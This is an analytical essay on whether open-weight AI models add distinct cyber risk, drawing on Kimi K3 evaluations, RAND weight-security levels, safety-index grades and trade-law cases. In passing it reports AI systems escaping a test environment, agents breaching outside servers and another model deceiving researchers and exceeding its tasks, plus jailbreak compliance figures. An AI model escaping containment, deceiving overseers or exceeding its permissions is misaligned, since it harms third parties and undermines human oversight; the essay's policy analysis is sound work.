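Kimi K3 was an early chance to examine whether releasing model weights creates a distinct risk. AISI and CAISI tested it together shortly before its weights were due to be released, and published the results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

K3 was tested on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, to measure how far it could get towards a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which allows an attacker to hijack the target. K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average. The benchmark also gives credit for partial progress, and by that measure K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3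 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the same attack, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, because the test network had no defenders responding and no penalty for setting off alarms.

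K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen requests, to measure the models' full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on.

Later tests support the same conclusion. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran K3 on its own servers and found that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved one as of the end of 2025. K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest tests, which involve finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thought the best closed models owed their lead more to reliability over a long operation than to greater knowledge of security.

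Moonshot then released the weights of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI (2026) found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* that it roughly equalled Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic had released in June. The comparison used three new simulated networks with stronger security, which answers part of the complaint about the older one. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held, but that the models anyone could download had become better at hacking. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. According to Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest range AISI has built.

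### Less guarded or more capable

These results suggest that both K3 and the best closed models carried risk. K3 had weaker safeguards and would soon be available for anyone to download, but it was much worse at writing exploits. The closed models could do more damage, but the testers had turned off safeguards that stayed on for ordinary customers.

The figures for the closed models therefore show what the models can do, which may be much more than a member of the public with an account can get from them. If the safeguards work well, an attacker in July 2026 might have got further with K3, which averaged 17 steps, than with a closed model capable of 28.5, but if they work badly, the closed models were more dangerous. The answer depends on *s*, as it did in the invented example, and the joint assessment gives no figure for *s*. Insiders and thieves might also get a closed model without its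 safeguards.

Some dangers seem to have little to do with releasing weights. In August 2026 researchers reported that K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) added that similar breaches had involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The value of *b* depends on which danger a rule addresses. A good-faith rule about models that nobody can monitor or recall would fall mainly on open developers, so a closed developer who proposed it would reveal little about its motive. A good-faith rule about the most dangerous hacking ability, wherever it appears, would probably fall on closed developers first. If a closed developer says it is worried about hacking in general but asks only for limits on releasing weights, the distinct risk from open models explains part of why the burden falls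 on its rivals, but not why the developer left out its own models.

### Marginal risk

Supporters of open models often argue that regulators should count only a model's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other tools allow. In August 2025 AI Frontiers argued that even the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage, and that there was little evidence that open models added much to catastrophic risk. It also pointed out that some protections work outside the model, since security companies fix vulnerabilities, banks block suspicious payments, and suppliers control the ingredients of dangerous weapons.

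The principle seems right, and the definition of *C* above already includes it. The factual claim is now out of date, at least for hacking. The jumps of April 2026 came eight months after the essay, and K3 completed its simulated attack three months after that. The point about other protections still holds, although they work better against some threats than others. A supplier can refuse to sell someone a dangerous pathogen, but an attacker doesn't need a supplier to exploit an unpatched flaw in old software.

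A harder problem is choosing what to compare a new model with. Other open models are the better comparison for judging a release, because attackers can already use them without restriction. Compared with GLM-5.2, the best open model before it, K3 added six steps on the simulated network and eight percentage points on the exploit test. Compared with the best closed models, K3 added no new ability, since four of them could already complete the same attack, but this comparison assumes that a guarded model is as useful to an attacker as an unguarded one. Closed models should still be considered, because their safeguards sometimes fail.

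If each developer compares its model with the last one released, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk grows large. A regulator who cares about the total would need to set a threshold in advance and check whether the next release would push the total past it.

### What openness is good for

Opponents of restrictions can point to real benefits, and AISI lists several in the same study that measures the danger. An organisation can run an open model without sending data to its developer and can adapt the model to its own work. The developer can't later change or discontinue that model. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. AI Frontiers adds that auditors with the weights can look for hidden faults or planted backdoors. An article in Just Security that argues for restricting Chinese models concedes that people can inspect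 them and run them entirely on American hardware.

Many of these benefits do not require developers to release the weights of every new model right away. A hospital that wants to keep its records private may be satisfied with a model six months behind the best. Researchers who study how the most capable models behave have a stronger case for early release, because a weaker model may not behave the same way. A closed developer could give them supervised access to its weights, but it would then choose who studied its products.

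Of the benefits of release, defence bears most directly on hacking. A small organisation may have old code that no security specialist has reviewed, and an open model would let it search for flaws cheaply without showing the code to anyone. Attackers can search the same code, though. The defender has to fix a flaw and get the fix to every user, while the attacker needs to find only one user who hasn't installed it. It therefore makes sense to give defenders a head start with closed models, but this helps only those who can get access and are willing to send their code to another company. The size of *D*, and how much release adds to it, are probably the least understood parts of the calculation.

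Open models also support competition, which would matter even if they added nothing to security. AI Frontiers warns that if only closed developers offer the most capable models, everyone else will have to rent an essential technology from a few firms. By its count, developers had already shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's open Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. The essay acknowledges that openness may not guarantee independence, since the best models are expensive to build and their licences may restrict commercial use. K3's licence, for example, does restrict it. Still, a rule that ended the release of capable open models would harm people who have nothing to do with hacking, and its supporters should weigh that harm even if the danger is real.

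### Making open models safer

A developer can't monitor a model after releasing it, but it can change what the model learns before release. Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject from the training data, so the model never learns it and an attacker has less to recover. AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective as defences added after training when someone deliberately retrained a model to be harmful. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance. AISI reports that Anthropic also used this method to reduce harmful abilities while keeping useful ones.

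Nobody can filter such a huge quantity of text perfectly, and a user can still give the model documents on the missing subject. Filtering is also likely to work better for specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, than for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

A developer can also test for the worst case before release. Ordinary tests measure the model as the developer trained it, but an attacker may train it further, so AISI considers it crucial to retrain an open-weight model adversarially and then measure what it can do. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies to be as capable as it could make them at biology and hacking. OpenAI reported that these copies still fell short of o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. They were perhaps slightly better at biology than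 existing open models, but did not substantially advance what open models could do.

This was a good test because it measured the danger of release itself, including the loss of trained refusals. It also compared the result with both open and closed models, so readers could choose their own baseline for marginal risk. Its main weakness is that it shows only the worst that OpenAI's researchers could achieve in 2025. Attackers may later find better training methods or combine the model with better tools, and OpenAI can't take back the weights.

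Moonshot's work on K3.1 Pro shows how hard it is to filter out hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company announced the work amid growing fears of AI-powered attacks. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily as training continued. It traced the rise to security-related data in an intermediate stage of training and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, where a model learns by practising tasks. It removed both before the open release but kept general programming tasks.

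Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the original K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removals cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since K3. General programming skill presumably accounts for much of the improvement that remained.

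Timing may be another reason the effect was small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the removals could not affect anything K3 had already learned. The scores also measure the model only as released and, unlike OpenAI's worst-case test, don't show how much ability an attacker could restore with further training.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a before-and-after comparison that makes its precaution look modest. Its stated principle for releases is that its open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and AISI's later comparison is roughly consistent with that. The marginal risk compared with other open models may have been small too, since Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored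 85.7% on the same test. Yet the score of Moonshot's own open models more than doubled within about three months. The principle limits open models only relative to the best closed ones, so if closed developers keep improving their models' hacking ability, Moonshot can follow it and still release a more dangerous model each time.

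## Do weak security and missing safety tests create a distinct risk?

A closed developer controls its model only as long as nobody else has a copy of the weights. A thief who copied them would get the result of the developer's spending on training, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4. The thief would then need only the model's basic design, which the weights themselves may reveal, and computers to run it on. In 2024 RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or pieces of words.

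A theft is therefore a release that the developer didn't choose. In the formula for expected harm, it lowers *s* and raises *T*, just as publication does. *R*, the number of attempts at misuse, may be lower after a theft, because a thief may keep the model private, while publication gives it to everyone at once. But anyone who can steal a well-guarded model is probably more capable than the average downloader, and defenders may not know that they need to prepare.

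RAND reported in 2024 that a leading model had already leaked irreversibly once or perhaps twice, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both companies have published the weights of other models, so these leaks probably did less damage than the leak of a model its developer never meant to share.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and listed the minimum measures it thought each level would require. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

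| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Storing weights only on servers, tracking every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval of sensitive access by more than one person |
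| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network, eight independent layers of security |

The limits on outgoing data work because the largest models are so big. Copying two terabytes through a connection capped at one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

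RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels, SL1 and SL2, and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. A law requiring SL2 would therefore have firmer expert support than one requiring SL4, even though SL4 addresses a more serious threat.

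### What developers have promised and shown

Anthropic has published an unusual amount about how it secures its model weights. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, requires a standard called ASL-3 for its more capable models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten of the controls it uses, including limits on outgoing data and a second employee's approval for access to weights. It said these controls protect against most non-state attackers.

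That falls somewhat short of RAND's SL3, which covers disgruntled employees. Anthropic leaves out "sophisticated insiders", the employees best placed to steal a model. It defines them as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

Anthropic used to require itself to protect against state hackers once its models became capable enough. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that since February 2026 the company has listed RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it would fall behind if it took on such burdens alone. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning, and note that Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had. But a recommendation places no burden on Anthropic until somebody enforces it. Backing a law that required SL4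 would be much better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic would be asking for a burden it does not yet carry.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic meets even its current standard. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that it doesn't. The policy covers theft by corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic runs its models in Amazon and Google data centres. According to the post, those companies could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business. The argument depends partly on whether a company's own cloud supplier should count as a corporate espionage team, but Anthropic's controls over its own staff would not prevent this kind of theft.

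Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, was secure against the most capable state attackers. It also disclosed that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a vendor's platform to obtain a key to several models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The contractors could access it for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, so Anthropic was able to cut off their access, and it did so within 90 minutes of finding out. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could have done nothing about the copies.

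None of this shows whether Anthropic's security is better or worse than its competitors'. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the broadest recent comparison of developers, does not try to judge how well companies protect their weights, because companies rarely disclose enough. Outsiders therefore mostly cannot test a proposer's claim that its rivals are careless with their weights.

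### Who would bear a duty to guard weights

A duty to guard weights would fall mainly on closed developers because, as RAND points out, there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has made it public. Suppose Cedar, the invented developer that publishes its weights, proposes that every developer must reach SL4 before it may keep a dangerous model. Ash and Birch would have to rebuild their data centres, while Cedar would pay very little. Cedar would fail the cost-incidence test, even though only Ash and Birch have unpublished weights that could be stolen. Ash would pass the test if it proposed the same rule.

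Open developers do have some secrets, because they hold each model privately before its release and some keep versions they never publish. A thief who took Moonshot's unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, or the copies of gpt-oss that OpenAI made dangerous for its tests, would get something the public release doesn't offer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's security levels to the know-how behind a model, which an open developer may also keep secret. A well-drafted security duty would cover all of these and exempt only the weights that anyone can already download.

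### What a safety test changes

When a safety test is missing, the developer has to choose safeguards and a release date without knowing *C*, the harm the model could do, although the missing test doesn't make the model itself any more dangerous.

Suppose one in ten of the models Ash and Birch build is too dangerous to release. Ash's tests catch eight out of ten of these, and Ash holds them back. Birch doesn't test. Out of every 100 models each company builds, Ash releases 2 dangerous ones and Birch releases 10. But if Ash runs the tests and releases everything anyway, it also releases 10 dangerous models. A test reduces risk only if a bad result can change what the developer does, so a comparison of developers should cover both how they test and how they respond to the results.

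### Comparing developers' tests

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

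The risk-assessment grade is the most relevant here. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F |
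| xAI | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

All four companies that failed on risk assessment are known for open-weight models. If the grades are roughly right, a good-faith rule requiring safety tests would cost Anthropic, OpenAI and Google much less than it would cost these rivals. In the earlier calculation, *b* would be high, and the lopsided burden would be weak evidence about why a leading company wanted the rule.

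The grades have several weaknesses as evidence for such a rule. The institute acknowledges that it can't always tell a company that tests badly from one that publishes little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Four companies did not answer the survey, including three of those that failed on risk assessment. Z.ai did answer and still failed, so missing survey answers don't explain every low grade.

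The overall grades also depend on factors that have little to do with testing. One is whether a company protects its safeguards against further training by users, which is very hard for anyone who publishes weights. Another is how the company engages with proposed safety laws. A developer that supports regulation may therefore get a better overall grade, and it would be circular to use that grade as evidence that its rivals need regulating. The risk-assessment grade mostly avoids this problem because it covers tests companies have run. However, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

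### Late safety reports

Closed developers have also released models without timely safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing tests and limitations, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card about six weeks later. Outsiders could not check the companies' tests during those weeks, while people were using the models, though a late report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests.

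The two companies' safety practices have since diverged. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has expanded its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models. xAI has also published a framework, but the institute found no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey and fell from fourth to seventh in its ranking. In the invented example, xAI would resemble the version of Ash that tests its models and releases them all anyway.

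### DeepSeek and gpt-oss

Comparing two open models can separate the effects of carelessness from those of openness, since neither developer can monitor or recall its model after release. In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's testing body, compared several DeepSeek models with American ones that included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The testers sent overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's training to refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

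The 8% is a combined figure, so it doesn't isolate gpt-oss. Still, the size of the difference suggests that DeepSeek could have trained its models to refuse much more reliably and still published the weights. A blanket ban on open weights would treat the two developers alike and give DeepSeek no reason to improve.

The comparison is less informative about determined attackers. Anyone with the weights and some skill can train the refusals out of gpt-oss too, so its resistance to jailbreaks mainly protects against people who use the model unmodified, perhaps through a hosting company. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is more informative about skilled attackers.

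### How neutral is the evaluator?

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the success of American companies, and this may influence what CAISI chooses to measure. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, included a "CCP alignment score", which measures how often a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. It is reasonable to measure censorship, but censorship has little bearing on whether a model helps someone attack a network. A rule about hacking would not need the score, though a government looking for reasons to restrict Chinese models as such would find it useful.

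The measurements themselves look less partisan. In the same evaluation, CAISI reported that K2 Thinking outscored gpt-oss on seven of eight capability tests. The department has not always spared American companies, either. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of the model's release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Open weights also make this kind of bias easier to catch. Researchers in China or Europe can download the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, send them the same requests and count the refusals. But they can't correct for what CAISI chose not to test. A law based only on evaluations of Chinese models would miss Mistral, a European company that had the lowest overall score in the safety index. It seems reasonable to trust CAISI's figures provisionally, check them where possible, and insist that any rule based on them apply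 the same test to every developer.

### Failures at the leading closed developers

The companies with the best grades also had serious failures in 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic ran all its traffic from human-feedback contractors without the filters that block requests about biological weapons. This traffic included about 133 million exchanges and involved roughly 50,000 people, according to the commentary on Anthropic's August report. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught. A later search of the saved conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. Nobody outside the company has audited this account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside audit of the reports, has not asked for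 one.

Outside review can matter even for a company that tests extensively. Anthropic's February report rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and thought it did not adequately support the rating. This doesn't mean the risk was high, but it shows why a testing rule should let somebody other than the developer judge the results.

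Tests can also cause harm. Developers often switch off safeguards to measure a model's full ability, so a mistake in the test setup can let an unguarded model reach the internet. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took complete control of at least one machine. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, and the fourth in a set the first scan had missed.

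These disclosures make OpenAI and Anthropic look worse than companies that have disclosed nothing. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not mean they had no such incidents, since no law required them to tell the public. Meta later disclosed one. Counting reported incidents would therefore tend to penalize the companies that disclose them, and requiring every company to report would produce a fairer comparison.

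### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because its own tests showed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so the company probably lost something by cancelling it.

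This is good evidence that tests can change a developer's behaviour, which the invented example requires. It is weaker evidence that they will do so next time, since OpenAI set the standard and decided whether the model met it. Anthropic made a similar choice in August, when it said it had no current plans to release a stronger model it calls Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model can still be stolen, so holding it back makes weight security more important.

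Companies are under strong pressure to spend less time on safety. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose investors. He reports that OpenAI has cut its testing time in response to such pressure. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

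### The cost of changing

A developer can choose to fix weak security and missing tests without changing its business model. A closed developer can improve its security and still sell access, and an open developer can test a model thoroughly and still publish it. By contrast, a developer can never regain control of a model after publishing it.

The burden of better security depends on the level. Most of SL2 is good practice that many companies outside AI already follow. SL3 requires restrictions on the company's own staff, and SL4 slows research considerably, because fewer people can work directly with the models and developers may need different hardware in their data centres. According to RAND's 2024 assessment, meeting SL5 immediately would be impossible, so if a law required it, closed developers could comply only by not having dangerous models. They could fairly object to that, just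 as open developers object to a requirement to recall published weights.

Testing usually burdens developers mainly by delaying release, and they also lose any model that fails. Developers of open models must do more of the work before release, including retraining the model as an attacker would, because they can't fix a published copy afterwards. Thomas argues that these burdens would not keep competitors out, since companies already spend billions of dollars on computing for the most capable models. That is plausible for Google or Alibaba, but less so for a small company that adapts someone else's open model for a few thousand dollars and then has to pay for the same tests. Legislators could exempt adaptations that add no dangerous ability, or fund the tests, and the small company would then have no reason to give up its product.

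## How do courts and trade tribunals tell protection from protectionism?

Judges have long dealt with governments that burden outsiders in the name of safety. A state might ban another state's fish because they carry disease or because it wants to protect local bait dealers from competition, and the wording of the law could be the same in both cases. American constitutional law and international trade law each have a way to distinguish these cases.

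The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts infer from this a limit on the states, usually called the dormant Commerce Clause. If a state law burdens trade between states only incidentally, a court upholds it unless the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. If the law discriminates against outsiders, in its text or in practice, the state must show that the law serves a legitimate local purpose and that no available non-discriminatory measure would serve that purpose equally well.

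Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must treat imports no less favourably than "like" domestic products. Howse and Tuerk describe non-discrimination as the fundamental limit that the original General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) placed on domestic regulation. A government that breaks this rule can invoke a list of exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. The later Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies the same duty to mandatory product standards but has no such list, so tribunals have to consider the government's reasons when they decide whether a standard breaches the duty.

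### When the outsiders' goods carry the danger

The baitfish dispute is a real case, *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), which the state won in the U.S. Supreme Court. Maine had banned imports of live baitfish, but Robert Taylor, who ran a bait business there, ordered 158,000 golden shiners, a kind of minnow, from outside the state. Federal prosecutors charged him under a law against trading in wildlife in violation of state law, and he argued that Maine's ban was unconstitutional. Because the ban openly singled out fish from elsewhere, Maine had to meet the stricter test.

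Scientists testified for the prosecution that baitfish from other states often carried three parasites that were not common in Maine's wild fish. An examination of Taylor's shipment found two of them. Shipments might also contain other species that would eat native fish or compete with them. Nobody had a good way to check, because there were about 70 fish to the pound and looking for parasites meant killing the fish. Scientists could certify a whole shipment of salmon or trout by examining a sample, but they had not worked out how to do this for baitfish. Taylor's own expert agreed that no such method existed, but he thought nobody had bothered to develop one because the parasites were no real threat in the wild.

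The Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one. It accepted the trial judge's finding that the danger was uncertain, and held that Maine did not have to wait for scientists to agree before guarding against damage that might be irreversible. Maine also did not have to invent an inspection method, because the "abstract possibility" of an alternative does not make it available. But the Court added that Maine might no longer be able to justify the ban if the bait dealers developed an accepted test themselves. The dealers therefore had a possible way to escape the ban, somewhat as they would under a risk-targeted rule, although they would have had to pay for the research and perhaps go back to court.

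Justice Stevens dissented, pointing out that Maine was the only state with a flat ban and that it had a flourishing bait industry. He argued that doubts about the danger and the alternatives should count against a state that openly discriminates, since the state has to prove its case. He agreed with the majority on the test but not on who should lose when the evidence is unclear. The majority's answer seems better when the harm cannot be undone, and Stevens's when the government could easily settle the doubt but chooses not to.

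The danger was much better documented in a dispute about asbestos. France had banned asbestos but still allowed substitute fibres such as cellulose, glass and a synthetic called PVA. Canada, which exported asbestos, complained to the WTO. The panel that first heard the case decided that asbestos and the substitutes were like products, because one could replace another in a few uses. It refused to consider health risks at this stage, reasoning that the treaty dealt with them in its list of exceptions. It then upheld the ban under the health exception.

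In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from such panels, reversed the finding that the fibres were alike. Tribunals usually compare products by their physical properties, uses, tariff classification, and consumers' tastes and habits. Asbestos causes cancers that kill nearly everyone who develops them, and the Appellate Body considered this a defining physical property. It also expected the danger to influence buyers, since a manufacturer may avoid a fibre that could frighten its customers or expose it to lawsuits.

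The reversal changed who had to prove what. A government that relies on the health exception must justify its ban. But if a danger makes two products physically very different, the complaining country must show that they compete closely enough to count as alike. The Appellate Body thought Canada faced "a very heavy burden" and had not met it. It also agreed with the panel that the ban qualified for the health exception. Canada's proposed alternative, the controlled use of asbestos, would not have achieved France's aim of halting the spread of asbestos-related disease.

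The reasoning was more controversial than the result. One of the three members who heard the appeal thought the cancer risk alone was enough to make the fibres unlike, and questioned whether likeness should be mainly an economic matter. An academic study of the dispute, *EC – Asbestos*, left open whether it was a turning point or "just a badly reasoned case". The member's doubt seems justified. If a danger matters because it puts buyers off, it will matter less when buyers ignore it, as many smokers do, or when it falls on somebody else. The risk that a stranger could use an AI model in an attack gives people little reason not to download it.

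### When outsiders bear the cost

Maine's law named outsiders, but a law whose text treats everyone alike can also cost only outsiders money. In the early 1970s North Carolina required closed containers of apples to carry either the federal grade or no grade. The state said it wanted to prevent confusion, because seven of the 13 states that sent it apples had their own grading systems with similar labels.

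Washington State grew about 30% of America's apples and had spent about 60 years building an inspection system whose grades always equalled or exceeded the federal ones. Its growers shipped about 40 million containers a year with those grades printed on them, and nearly 500,000 went to North Carolina. To sell there, the growers would have had to blot out the labels, repack the apples or stop using printed containers, while North Carolina's own growers could carry on as before.

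In *Hunt v. Washington Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the law discriminated in three ways. It raised costs for Washington's growers but not for local ones. It took away a competitive advantage that Washington had earned through expensive inspections. It also made Washington's growers sell superior apples under a lower grade, which protected local growers from better fruit. The second effect resembles the scrubber rule's effect on low-sulphur coal, since both rules penalised producers for having already done something useful.

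The Court also doubted that the law helped consumers. Any confusion over Washington's grades could only benefit buyers, and shops did not usually sell apples in the closed containers the law covered. North Carolina could have let growers use a state grade if they printed the federal one beside it. The Court struck the law down.

A year later, in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland*, the Court upheld a law whose burden fell entirely on companies that traded across state lines, nearly all of them from outside Maryland. During the 1973 petrol shortage, a Maryland survey found that oil companies favoured the stations they ran themselves, so the state banned petroleum producers and refiners from operating petrol stations. Nobody produced or refined petroleum in Maryland, so the ban affected no local refiners. Some of the companies sold cheap petrol only through their own stations and said they might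 have to leave the state.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that a burden falling on interstate companies did not by itself show discrimination. Out-of-state retailers that did not refine oil, such as Sears, could still run stations and compete with local dealers on equal terms. Petrol would still flow into Maryland, though some business might move from one interstate supplier to another. The Court wrote that the Commerce Clause protects "the interstate market, not particular interstate firms". In a footnote, it contrasted Maryland's law with laws like North Carolina's, which can increase local goods' share of the market.

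Because the majority found no discrimination, it did not require Maryland to prove that the ban was necessary. It accepted that consumers might lose the cheapest stations but left the legislature to judge whether the law was wise, so a bad law can pass this test.

Justice Blackmun disagreed with the majority and thought the law discriminated against out-of-state companies. By his count, they owned 197 of the 199 stations that refiners would have to give up, and a Maryland company owned the other two. He wrote that local businesses ran more than 99% of the stations that the law shielded from the refiners' competition. He warned that a state could now ban local businesses' strongest out-of-state competitors and defend the ban by pointing to the weaker ones it had spared. He also considered whether Maryland had justified the law, which the majority had not required it to do. He saw no proof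 that any significant portion of the oil companies had behaved unfairly, and both state and federal law already prohibited the conduct Maryland complained of. The legislature had also exempted wholesalers, who were local businesses and had apparently lobbied for the exemption.

Stevens wrote the majority opinion in Exxon, and eight years later Blackmun wrote the one that upheld Maine's ban. Stevens was strict with laws that openly discriminated against outsiders but lenient with laws that merely affected them more. Blackmun wanted a justification for both kinds of law and was more willing than Stevens to accept one supported by evidence. His approach seems better suited to rules whose burden falls unevenly. The Exxon majority was right that an uneven burden cannot decide a case by itself, but the burden was a good reason to ask Maryland whether a narrower law would have worked.

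### When a rule spares the same danger elsewhere

To reduce smoking among young people, the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, strawberry and chocolate in 2009, but exempted menthol. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while American companies made most of the menthol ones, and Indonesia complained to the WTO.

Clove and menthol have similar effects. According to the WTO Appellate Body's *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012), clove cigarettes contain eugenol, which dentists use as an anaesthetic, and menthol reportedly makes smokers less sensitive to harsh chemicals. ASIL's *The WTO Appellate Body Outlaws Discrimination in U.S. Flavored Cigarette Ban* explains that the Appellate Body also relied on a finding that the two kinds of cigarette were similar for young people starting to smoke. The Appellate Body concluded that clove and menthol cigarettes were like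 products.

The Appellate Body did not find the law unlawful simply because it hurt Indonesian exporters more. Under the agreement on technical barriers, a government may harm imports if the harm "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". Broude and Levy (2014) explain that competition between products determines which ones to compare, while the purpose of the regulation matters when comparing how the government treats them. The legal scholar Robert Howse (2012) defended the approach in *More from Rob Howse on the Clove Cigarettes Case*. It permits a lopsided effect only if the government can explain it.

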